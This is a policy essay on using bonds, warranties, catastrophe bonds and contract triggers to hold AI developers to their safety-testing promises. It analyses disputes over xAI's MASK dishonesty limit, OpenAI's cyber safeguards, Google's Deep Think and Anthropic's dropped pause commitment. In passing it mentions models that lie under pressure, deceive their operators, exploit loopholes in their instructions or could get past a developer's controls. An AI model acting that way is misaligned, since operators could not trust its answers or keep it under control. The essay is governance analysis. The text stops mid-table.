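Suppose the developer in the running example offered its business customers these terms:

1. Before release, the developer ran every test on the attached list on the version it released, with at least the staff hours and computing power shown for each.
2. It will keep the test records for three years.
3. An independent auditor, whom the customers choose, may read the records and interview the testers once for each release.
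4. If the first statement is false, each customer may claim back its fees for the previous 12 months without proving a loss.

Item 1 replaces "full effort" with things an auditor can count, although staff can log the hours without trying very hard.

Warranty claims could be large enough to deter a developer from skipping the tests. Suppose these customers pay the developer $3 billion a year. If all of them claimed after a breach, the developer would lose more than the $2.2 billion that the earlier bond required. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.02, its net expected penalty would be $540 million, more than the $400 million it would gain by skipping the tests. The developer would also avoid the $111 million annual cost of locking up a bond.

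But customers that account for at least 74% of the revenue would have to claim. If customers with only a quarter of the revenue did, the expected penalty would fall to $135 million. Many customers would not hear about the finding, and others would not want a dispute with a supplier they depend on. The contract could instead credit every customer automatically once the auditor reported a breach. A mistaken report would then cost an honest developer $3 billion, so the developer would insist on the right to challenge the report first.

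Without item 3, a customer could discover a breach only through a leak or a whistleblower. The value of p would then depend entirely on other people's efforts, and customers would add only their warranty claims.

A bank that pays $2 million a year for the chatbot has probably lost nothing if the developer breaches its testing warranty. Ordinary damages would be close to zero, and a court might treat the refund as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The developer could reduce that risk by charging a separate fee for tested models and refunding only the fee. If the fee added 5% to the price, all the refunds together would come to $150 million and the expected penalty to $27 million, which is too little to deter a breach.

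Customers may be willing to pay much less for a warranty than the tests it covers are worth to society. Suppose the tests reduce the expected harm to the public from a release by $500 million, while the developer would gain $400 million by skipping them. Society is then better off if the developer runs the tests. If the developer's 2,000 business customers would together suffer 2% of the harm, the tests are worth $10 million to them, or $5,000 each. The other $490 million of benefit would go to people who pay nothing for the warranty. Customers might even prefer that the developer breach the warranty, since they would get the new model four weeks sooner.

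This last problem is smaller for tests of dangers that would harm the customer. A bank that lets an AI agent move money has a strong interest in whether the developer checked that the agent cannot be tricked and doesn't deceive its operators. I expect warranties on such tests to appear well before warranties on tests for biological weapons.

### Customers that can demand to look

Large customers can ask for more than a signed promise, as they already do with security audits. OpenAI gives business customers, on request and at most once a year, an independent auditor's report on its security controls. Anthropic offers similar reports, including a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers whether controls worked over a period of time and not only whether they existed on one day. Outside auditors check these claims about internal processes because customers worry about their own data.

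A safety-testing report could work the same way. One report would serve every customer, so its cost per customer would be small. If the inspection raised p to 0.6, the customers who claim would need to account for only 23% of the revenue, instead of 74%. A few very large buyers could make up that share. They could also write a right to inspect into their contracts and enforce it by threatening to leave, which may worry a developer more than a refund.

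Governments have a better reason than banks to pay for this, because the strangers who benefit are their own citizens. A developer that sells the same model to everyone would also have to test it for everyone, so one demanding government could protect all its users. (A government that bought a specially adapted version would have to make sure that the warranty covered the model underneath.)

The US government has already written a term that makes AI vendors pay for breaking a promise. In July 2025 an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor still has not complied after a reasonable time to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model. Because the payment covers an actual expense, it should be easy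 to enforce, but it is likely to be tiny compared with $400 million. The promise covers the model's answers, not the vendor's testing. The order also told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights where practicable, which limits their ability to inspect the models.

The False Claims Act is older and has more force. A company that knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. If the developer knowingly gave a false warranty about its tests in a $200 million federal contract, and a court treated the whole price as the loss, the developer would owe $600 million plus penalties. An employee who sued and proved this could receive $90 million or more, which is a strong reason to come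 forward.

Even $600 million deters the developer only if p exceeds q by at least two-thirds, so the reward to the employee may matter more than the size of the award. The government would also have to show that the false statement was material to its decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that continued payment in full after the government learns of a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that relied on the developer's model for daily work would find it hard to stop paying, and every further payment would weaken its case.

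## Bonds whose losses fall on investors

Two proposals from 2026 would have outside investors pay for a developer's broken promise, whereas customers, sureties and regulators all try to make the developer pay. Both adapt the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of extra cover against a Florida hurricane:

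1. The insurer sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the money.
2. Investors buy $100 million of bonds from the vehicle, which keeps their money in safe assets.
3. The insurer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a hurricane meets the trigger in the contract, the vehicle releases some or all of the money to pay claims, and the investors lose it.
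5. If no such hurricane strikes, the investors get their money back at the end, typically after three to five years.

Investors lock up a dollar for every dollar of cover, so the insurer doesn't have to worry that they will fail to pay, but they charge for tying up the money. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the market for cyber cover. Evans (2026) reports in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that investors had bought no cyber catastrophe bonds of the usual privately sold type that year by early September.

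### An AI catastrophe bond

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil wrote the AI Frontiers proposal for AI catastrophe bonds. The developer would take the insurer's place and pay a coupon with two parts, a base rate and a surcharge. The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices, so a riskier developer would pay more. (Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in such a market.)

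Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Investors in unfamiliar risks demand far more than their expected loss, so the coupon would be five to seven times that loss, or 10% to 14%. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the coupons would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, depending partly on whether governments made cover compulsory. An AI disaster would probably also drive down AI shares, so investors who held both would lose on both at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks.

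### An AI risk bond

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) concentrates on the failures of current systems, such as a model that exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps giving confident false answers. Each developer would write its own trigger into its bond, and if that event occurred, the investors' money would compensate the victims. The paper offers no standard list of triggers, because even developers cannot foresee every way their systems will misbehave, and a fixed list would soon be out of date.

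Its model has one investor with one dollar. The investor can buy a safe asset that returns r, or the bond, which returns R unless the AI system does enough harm to set off the trigger. In that case the investor loses the dollar. Z is the system's impact, negative for harm and positive for benefit, and the trigger is a negative number, τ. The bond pays victims if Z ≤ τ. Nobody knows the true odds, so the price depends on what the investor believes, which the model describes with a bell-shaped (logistic) curve with mean μ and spread s. The believed chance of a payout is then

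F = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

The investor dislikes risk, to a degree a. Investors keep moving their money until the two assets are equally attractive, which happens when

(1 − F)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

The return R therefore rises with F. If F is too high, no return is large enough and nobody buys the bond. The paper draws two propositions from this:

1. R falls as μ rises, so a developer whose system does more good on average borrows more cheaply.
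2. R rises with s whenever τ is below μ, so a developer that makes its system easier to understand also borrows more cheaply.

The table shows the effect with invented numbers. The safe asset returns 4%, a is 1, and the starting values are μ = 10, s = 5 and τ = −10.

| Change | Chance of a payout | Return above the safe asset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 3.4 points |
| The system is better on average (μ = 15) | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
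| The system is more predictable (s = 4) | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
| The trigger is harder to meet (τ = −15) | 0.7% | 1.2 points |

The last row is a problem for the proposal because a developer can cut its borrowing cost just as much by writing a trigger that is rarely met as by making its system safer.

Papyshev and colleagues reply that investors will demand a higher return on a bond with a weak trigger, or refuse to buy it. Investors would rely on accredited auditors to rate both the trigger and the developer's risk management, and would demand more if the ratings were poor. This is plausible for a vague trigger, since investors cannot tell how often it will be met. It is much less plausible for a clear but narrow trigger, which makes the bond safer for investors because they lose money only when the trigger is met. They would have to demand a higher return on a safer bond just because an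 auditor thought it was worse for the public.

### What the developer would feel

With either investor bond, the investors would lose their money in a disaster, and the developer would face only the price of additional cover.

Suppose the invented developer has a $100 million catastrophe bond, and that skipping its tests would save it $400 million but double the investors' expected loss from 2% to 4% a year. If the investors knew, they would raise the coupon by 10 to 14 points, or $10 million to $14 million a year. But if they have a 20% chance of learning of a real breach and a 2% chance of wrongly suspecting one, skipping the tests adds only about $2 million to the developer's expected coupon payments over a year. If the higher coupon lasted a year, deterring the developer would take a bond of $16 billion to $22 billion, several times the size Reti and Weil expect for the whole market.

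The AI risk bond ties a developer's costs to its conduct even more weakly. In the paper's model, investors set the return when they buy, so a developer that cut corners afterwards would pay nothing extra until it sold another bond.

Investor bonds could make a developer less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Suppose a disaster would leave the developer owing $500 million. Without cover, each extra percentage point of risk costs it $5 million a year in expected damages. With $500 million of cover, investors bear those damages, but the developer's coupon payments would rise by $25 million to $35 million a year if investors noticed the whole increase in risk. The bond therefore makes the developer more careful only if investors notice more than about a fifth of the increase at the $25 million figure, or a seventh at $35 million. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that insurance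 can encourage risk-taking, but argues that insurers often reduce harm where the insured had too little reason to take care. An AI developer that would never pay for most of the harm it caused is in that position.

Both proposals also pay out when harm occurs, not when a developer fails to follow a process. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger. Court awards are accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above some limit, is quick to confirm but hard to choose well. A threshold for losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court decides whether to release it.

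Only the Catastrophic Risk Index could respond to a skipped test on a harmless model, and only if somebody had inspected the developer's records. A regulator with access to that inspection could simply make the developer forfeit its own money. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits, because developers know far more about the risk than investors do and someone still has to measure it. Weil contributed to their report, but contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

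### When the issuer writes its own trigger

Sustainability-linked bonds are the best evidence on issuer-written triggers. A company sells an ordinary bond and promises to pay more interest if it misses an environmental or social target that it chose. The Italian power company Enel sold the first in 2019. The money flows differently from the way it does in a catastrophe bond:

| | Safety bond | Catastrophe bond | Sustainability-linked bond |
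|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The developer breaks its promise | A defined disaster occurs | The company misses its target |
| Who loses money | The developer | Investors | The company |
| Who receives it | The beneficiary | The sponsor or the victims | Investors |

Companies that issue sustainability-linked bonds have tended to choose targets they expect to meet. Feldhutter et al. (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, estimate that the average chance of missing a target is 14% to 39% and conclude that the targets are easy to reach. They also find that prices depend strongly on the size of the penalty, so investors read the terms. This supports Papyshev and colleagues' claim that markets can price a contract. But holders of these bonds receive the penalty, so they have a reason to value a strict trigger. Buyers of an AI risk bond would lose money when it is triggered, so they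 would have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

IFC's *Making sustainability-linked bonds more impactful*, which examined every such bond sold before the end of 2021, identifies two ways companies can also weaken the penalty through its timing. They can set the deadline late. On a ten-year, €500 million bond with a penalty of a quarter of a percentage point, a company that misses a target in year three pays an extra €8.75 million in total, while one that misses it in year nine pays €1.25 million. They can also keep the right to buy the bond back early, which lets them cancel the remaining penalties.

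BNEF, a research company, found that a quarter of the 111 bonds it studied let the issuer buy them back before any penalty applied, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*. Some also let the issuer change its target after selling the bond, much as California lets AI developers change their safety frameworks. In *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact*, Godemer says issuers designed these terms to protect themselves, and that some had hundreds of millions of dollars in penalties at stake.

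Still, some companies have missed their targets and paid. The Greek power company PPC missed a target in 2022 on €775 million of debt, which raised its interest by half a percentage point, or about €4 million a year, according to S&P Global (2023). The pensions magazine IPE reported that Enel missed its 2023 target for carbon emissions from power generation, and the rate on ten of its bonds rose by a quarter of a point. By one estimate, this cost Enel $27 million in the first year. Other companies have met their targets. Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition* reports a score of 68% in July 2026 against a required 60%, so Tesco's rate stayed the same.

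GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argues that the early failures show the targets were not so easy. This is only partly convincing, because a company can choose an easy target and still miss it when circumstances change. Government energy policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine kept Enel from moving away from coal, and similar policies affected PPC. The record is growing quickly. Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025) reports that the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, which studies these bonds, counted more than 250 with deadlines in 2025, up from roughly 24 the year before.

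The best evidence for these bonds is in *The economics of sustainability linked bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024), which found that after selling one, companies cut their carbon emissions about seven percentage points a year faster than other companies. Companies that already planned to cut emissions may have been more likely to sell the bonds, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. An investor quoted in Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* thinks the penalties are too small to deter large companies, and that the real deterrent is that a missed target makes later borrowing more expensive.

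Sales of the bonds in the second quarter of 2026 were 65.6% lower than a year earlier, according to the World Bank's *Labeled Sustainable Bonds Quarterly Market Update* (2026). The European Commission must report by December 21, 2026, on whether to regulate them, according to de Witte's *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?* (2026).

An AI developer could borrow this design by promising its lenders more interest if an independent auditor found that it had skipped a test. This would be a real commitment because the developer would pay the penalty. On $10 billion of debt, Enel's quarter-point increase would cost only $25 million a year. Matching the $2.2 billion safety bond would take an extra 4.4 points a year for five years, and the developer would have to give up any right to repay the debt early. IPE reports that many responsible investors avoid sustainability-linked bonds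 because they do not want to profit from a company's failure. With a testing promise, that profit would be useful because it would give lenders a reason to look for breaches.

### When the trigger is fixed in advance

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had precise triggers that the issuer could not easily manipulate. After the 2014 Ebola crisis, the bank wanted money to reach the poorest countries quickly in an epidemic. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts with insurers. Donor countries helped pay the premiums.

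For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions, all of which had to hold:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that borrow from the bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an independent company

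COVID-19 first met the growth condition on March 31, 2020. The calculation required two weeks of data, so confirmation came in mid-April. The bank allocated $195.84 million among 64 countries on April 27 and finished transferring it by the end of September. Holders of the riskier bonds lost all their principal, and holders of the safer ones lost 16.67% of theirs, the maximum for that class in a coronavirus outbreak.

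The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. According to the bank, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions for payment. But an investor quoted in ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* conceded that the bonds had not provided fast funding. The contract had worked as written, so its terms were part of the problem. The bonds also covered Ebola, but when it broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, the facility paid $61.4 million from a separate cash fund rather than from investors' money. The bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

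Many poor countries also lacked the tests to prove that they had cases. This problem would be worse for an AI bond that paid out when a developer's tests revealed a dangerous ability, because the developer could avoid triggering the payout by testing less.

According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), no market for AI catastrophe bonds has formed because triggers that anyone can observe may have little to do with the harm. A bond triggered by a service outage or a decision to withdraw a model could pay when nobody needed the money, or fail to pay when customers had suffered losses.

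### Compensation without deterrence

A reasonable defense of both proposals is that compensation is valuable even if investors bear the loss and the developer's behavior doesn't change. The money is already in the vehicle, so victims get paid even if the developer or an insurer goes bankrupt. Papyshev and colleagues add that victims may otherwise get nothing, because they often cannot show that an AI system was defective or that anyone was careless. The European Union has abandoned a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier. With a well-chosen trigger, victims would not have to sue.

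A $500 million bond would cover 0.5% of the roughly $100 billion in direct damage from a catastrophe that Trout and colleagues consider. It would help victims of a smaller accident more, particularly one caused by a small developer, since a large developer that a court held liable could pay $500 million itself.

A government that wanted both compensation and honest testing could require both a catastrophe bond and a safety bond. A $100 million catastrophe bond would cost the hypothetical developer $10 million to $14 million a year and provide money for victims. The $2.2 billion safety bond, at about $156 million a year, would still be needed to give the developer a reason to run the tests.

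## What counts as a breach

A safety bond works only if the contract defines the event that forfeits the money. In the running example, the developer forfeits the bond if it releases a model without running every dangerous-capability test at full effort. Anyone can prove that the model was released, but few people can prove that a test was skipped or run at less than full effort. A drafter can choose a trigger that is easier to prove, but such triggers usually have less to do with whether a model is safe.

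### Six things a claimant might have to prove

The simplest trigger is a missing document. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and did not answer questions about whether one existed, according to Fortune (2025). A missed deadline is equally easy to prove. In a draft of its safety framework dated February 20, 2025, xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months but took six. However, a company can meet either requirement with a document that has little substance.

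A contract can also define a breach by a number, such as a maximum score on a test of dishonesty. This rule is easy to apply if everyone agrees on the test and the developer publishes the result. It protects the public only to the extent that the test measures something dangerous.

Proving that a developer failed to do something, such as run a listed test, requires records or a witness. A judgment made in bad faith is even harder to prove. If a developer concludes that its model lacks a dangerous ability, a claimant would have to show that the people who reached that conclusion did not believe it.

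Lastly, a breach could be defined as harm, which is close to what the public cares about but comes too late to prevent anything. The threshold may also be very high. California's law, which xAI (2025) quotes in its December framework, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. KQED reported on an incident that fell outside that law, in which OpenAI's software broke into a private company's systems.

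Blockchain engineers have a useful way of sorting such faults. Networks such as Ethereum require the operators who process transactions to lock up a deposit, a practice called staking, and operators who misbehave can lose it. The engineers distinguish faults by who can recognize them:

- Software can prove some faults by computation. If an operator signs two conflicting versions of the same block of transactions, the two signatures are the proof.
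- Any informed observer would recognize others. If a service that reports the price of bitcoin puts it at one dollar, no program inside the network can check the real price, but people can.
- Nobody can attribute the rest. If a user complains that a server ignored a request and the server's operator replies that it never arrived, outsiders cannot tell who is at fault.

| Trigger | Ease of proof | Closeness to real safety | Kind of fault |
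|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Easy | Low | Close to provable by computation |
| Missed date | Easy | Low | Close to provable by computation |
| Number crossed | Easy if the test is fixed | Depends on the test | Provable by computation if the data are available |
| Act not done | Moderate with records, hard without | High | Recognizable with records, otherwise unattributable |
| Judgment in bad faith | Very hard | High | Usually unattributable |
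| Harm | Easy to see, often hard to trace to a cause | Very high, but too late | Recognizable, though the cause may not be |

Four recent disputes show how these triggers would apply to real promises. Suppose each company had put $2.2 billion in escrow and would forfeit the money if it released a model in breach of its own published framework.

### xAI and the 50% limit

The MASK benchmark measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model a question in a situation that rewards lying, ask it separately what it believes, and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

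xAI's framework of August 20, 2025 (xAI, 2025) made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK a criterion for deploying a model. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. The company said this raised no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also suggested that its safety training might have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer every question that showed no clear harmful intent.

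The limit had no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same model card that customers could use this one for general chat. xAI's best defense would have been the framework's final section, which allows that the benefits of a particular type of release may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. But xAI did not argue this in the card, and the section's example is a release to trusted parties who defend against cyberattacks.

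xAI would probably have forfeited the money, because a claimant could have proved the breach with just two documents that xAI itself had published. The Information reported the violation after Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed it out. It is doubtful that the forfeiture would have made anyone safer. A post on the watchdog's blog, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

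A numerical score is also less reliable than it looks. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, another xAI model scored 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, so the setting determined whether it passed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK. It gives no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the benchmark's instructions interfere with the copies' own. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a corrected MASK result, issued five days after the original.

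Each change may have had a good technical reason, but a bond that named only "MASK" would have left both sides arguing about which test it meant. The framework that xAI (2026) issued in June 2026 no longer has a MASK limit, and final release decisions depend partly on "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

### OpenAI and the ambiguous table

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

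OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table that lists safeguards for models rated High in cyber capability. One is protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, meaning use by OpenAI's own staff, and the table attaches no further condition to it. The same table describes a model that could get past OpenAI's controls as dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

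The Midas Project, another watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that it needed the safeguards only for a model with long-range autonomy, and that indirect tests and its own experts had found no such ability. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly.

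OpenAI had conceded much of the factual case, acknowledging that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for the formal safeguards report that such risks would require. The evidence on autonomy was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside testing company Irregular, found that the model finished none of the company's cyberattack scenarios from start to end and was weak at long-horizon planning. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

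The wording slightly favors the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post on the 2025 version, said High cyber capability "probably" requires the misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity. But OpenAI could point out that the column's heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and that the only misalignment risk in that row involves long-range autonomy.

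The money would probably have stayed where it was, at least until a long dispute ended. Courts often read unclear terms against the party that wrote them, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are also reluctant to order a forfeiture based on such terms. An on-demand bond would have paid out at once and left OpenAI to contest the payment afterward. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public could not tell in February whether the state was pursuing the matter.

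### Google and the updated model

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons at length. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Midas Project's case against the company. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but Gallagher found no new evaluations that Google had published for this update.

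A Google spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

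A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase, so Google probably had to run new evaluations. But the commitment Gallagher quotes requires Google to run evaluations, not to publish them, and Google maintained that it had run some. A claimant without access to the records could not have disproved this, so the $2.2 billion would not have been paid out. If the trigger had been a missing document, such as a public report on the updated model by release day, the claimant would have won easily.

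### Anthropic and the changed promise

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.

A bond on Anthropic's policy would not have paid out, because Anthropic changed its promise and Gallagher does not accuse it of breaking the old one. A bond on the fixed text of the earlier policy would have kept that commitment in force, but Anthropic would have owed nothing until it carried on when that policy required a pause. Only a contract that treated withdrawing the promise as a breach would have paid out in February.

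The dispute also raises the question of which document a bond would cover. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. A bond that covered "the developer's safety framework" could end up applying to whichever document contained the weaker commitments.

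### How much of a framework could be a trigger

All four disputes concern promises that were specific enough to argue about, but many promises are too vague for that. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each area first, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

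Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. The table gives the scores for some commitments that a bond might use:

| Commitment | Scores |
|---|---|
| To stay within a defined limit on acceptable risk | All 12 companies below 25% |
| To halt development if safeguards are inadequate | Four companies at 50%, the rest at 25% or below |
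| To repeat tests on a set schedule | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, most companies at 10% or below |
| To let outside evaluators publish without interference | All 12 companies at 0% |

These percentages do not measure how much of a framework a court could enforce. A company with a low score can still make a promise that would work as a trigger, as xAI did with its MASK limit despite scoring 16% overall. A framework can also earn points for describing in detail who makes decisions, which gives a claimant little to prove. The best candidates for triggers in the table are the testing schedules. Naver, for example, commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and a dated log could show whether it had.

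The study has other limits. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies wrote, not what they did, and their standard is deliberately ambitious for a young industry. Their organization, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy instead of the compliance framework, which they considered less comprehensive, so the result does not cover version 3. Even so, the median score of 18% suggests that a bond on a typical framework as written would enforce very little.

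### How a trigger can make things worse

A developer that would lose money for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Companies have weakened their wording even without a bond. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and that Grok 4, released in between, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. OpenAI formerly ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). A customer or government that wants a bond can insist on precise terms, but only if the developer needs its business enough to accept them.

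A badly placed trigger also discourages testing. Take again the model with a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability. If the model has it, the thorough test finds it 80% of the time and the weak test 10%. Suppose a developer that finds the ability must spend eight weeks adding safeguards, a delay that costs $800 million. The average cost of delay is then $320 million with the thorough test and $40 million with the weak one.

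A bond that covers only the safeguards makes this problem worse. A developer that found the ability might otherwise ignore its own rule with little consequence, but under the bond it must accept the delay or risk its deposit, so it has a stronger reason not to find the ability at all. The bond therefore has to cover the testing as well. Publication creates a similar problem, because a claimant could prove the xAI breach only from a figure that xAI had chosen to publish.

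Pressure can also distort how people interpret the results of an honest test. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports, though he does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. His account is not disinterested, because it supports the company's decision to drop the commitment, but he was also admitting a weakness in his own work. A $2.2 billion forfeiture would add to that pressure, and a claimant could rarely prove bad faith, because people under such pressure may sincerely persuade themselves that a system lacks the relevant capabilities.

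The GPT-5.3-Codex case shows the drawback of this most clearly. OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by rating the model High when it was unsure. If a large deposit had depended on that rating, the company would have had a strong reason to choose a lower one.

Christopher Painter, policy director at METR, described a related drift in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). Testers can show the limit of a model's ability by giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails some. But company reports easily slip into describing only what the model can do, which doesn't establish an upper limit. A contract can get the stronger evidence by requiring the developer to record which tasks the model failed.

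### A clause for the running example

Under the following terms, a developer loses its deposit if it fails to run the required tests or keep the required records. Test results don't affect the deposit, so a developer doesn't lose it for finding something alarming.

1. Before each release, the developer will run all 20 tests in the attached schedule on the version it releases. The schedule fixes the tasks, the scoring, the settings in which the model runs, and the minimum staff hours and computing power. The escrow holder keeps a copy, and changes to the developer's safety framework do not affect it.
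2. A release is any new or altered model that people outside the company can use, whatever the product is called.
3. The developer may add tests at any time. To remove or weaken one, it must publish the change and its reasons 90 days ahead, and the old schedule covers every release in that period. If a test proves faulty, the outside reviewer may approve a replacement sooner.
4. On the day each test ends, the developer will give the reviewer the dated logs, the model's answers, a list of the tasks it failed, and the hours and computing power used. It will give the escrow holder a digital fingerprint of these records and keep the originals for three years.
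5. The reviewer has three days to report a gap. The developer may fix any gap before release without penalty.
6. If the records of a test are missing on release day, the test counts as not run, whether or not the model has harmed anyone. The developer can rebut this only by showing that it lost the records through an event outside its control and that other evidence, such as computing bills, proves the test took place.
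7. A breach is material if a test is missing, if the developer ran it on a different version, or if the hours or computing power fell more than 10% below the minimum. Late filing and clerical errors are not material if the developer corrects them within ten days of notice.
8. A developer that is unsure what the schedule requires must ask for a ruling before release. It cannot rely on an interpretation that it first announces on or after release day.
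9. Each test with a material breach forfeits 5% of the deposit. Running the test after release does not restore the money.

Items 4 and 6 matter most because they make a missing test nearly as easy to prove as an operator's two conflicting signatures. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The escrow holder can therefore tell whether the developer filed on time, and an auditor can later check that nobody has altered the records. A developer that skipped a test would have to forge the records to hide it, and several employees would probably know about the forgery.

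If this raised the chance of forfeiture after a breach (p) from 0.2 to 0.6, and the fixes in items 5 and 7 kept the chance of wrongful forfeiture (q) at 0.05, the necessary bond would fall from $2.2 billion to about $730 million. An honest developer's yearly cost from wrongful forfeiture and the lock-up would fall from about $156 million to $73 million.

With a 5% share, the expected penalty for skipping a test about equals what the developer gains by skipping it. If the tests run one after another and take equally long, skipping one saves a twentieth of the four weeks, worth $20 million. Forfeiting 5% of $730 million costs about $36 million, and multiplying that by 0.55, the difference between p and q, gives an expected penalty of about $20 million. Because each skipped test carries its own penalty, a developer that has already missed one still has a reason to run the other 19.

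The review period has to be short because each week of delay costs the developer $100 million. A six-week review, like the one suggested earlier by analogy with building contracts, would cost more than the tests if it began only after they ended. Filing each record as its test finishes limits the extra wait to three days after the last test, which costs about $43 million. The developer would still bear that cost with each release, and would weigh it against what it gains from being believed.

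### What the clause still misses

Similar terms, written for each company's own tests, would have settled only one of the four disputes in a claimant's favor:

| Dispute | Outcome under the company's own framework | Outcome under a clause like this one |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Probably forfeits | Keeps its money, because it ran the test and recorded the result |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Probably keeps its money | Keeps its money, because the dispute is about safeguards and not tests |
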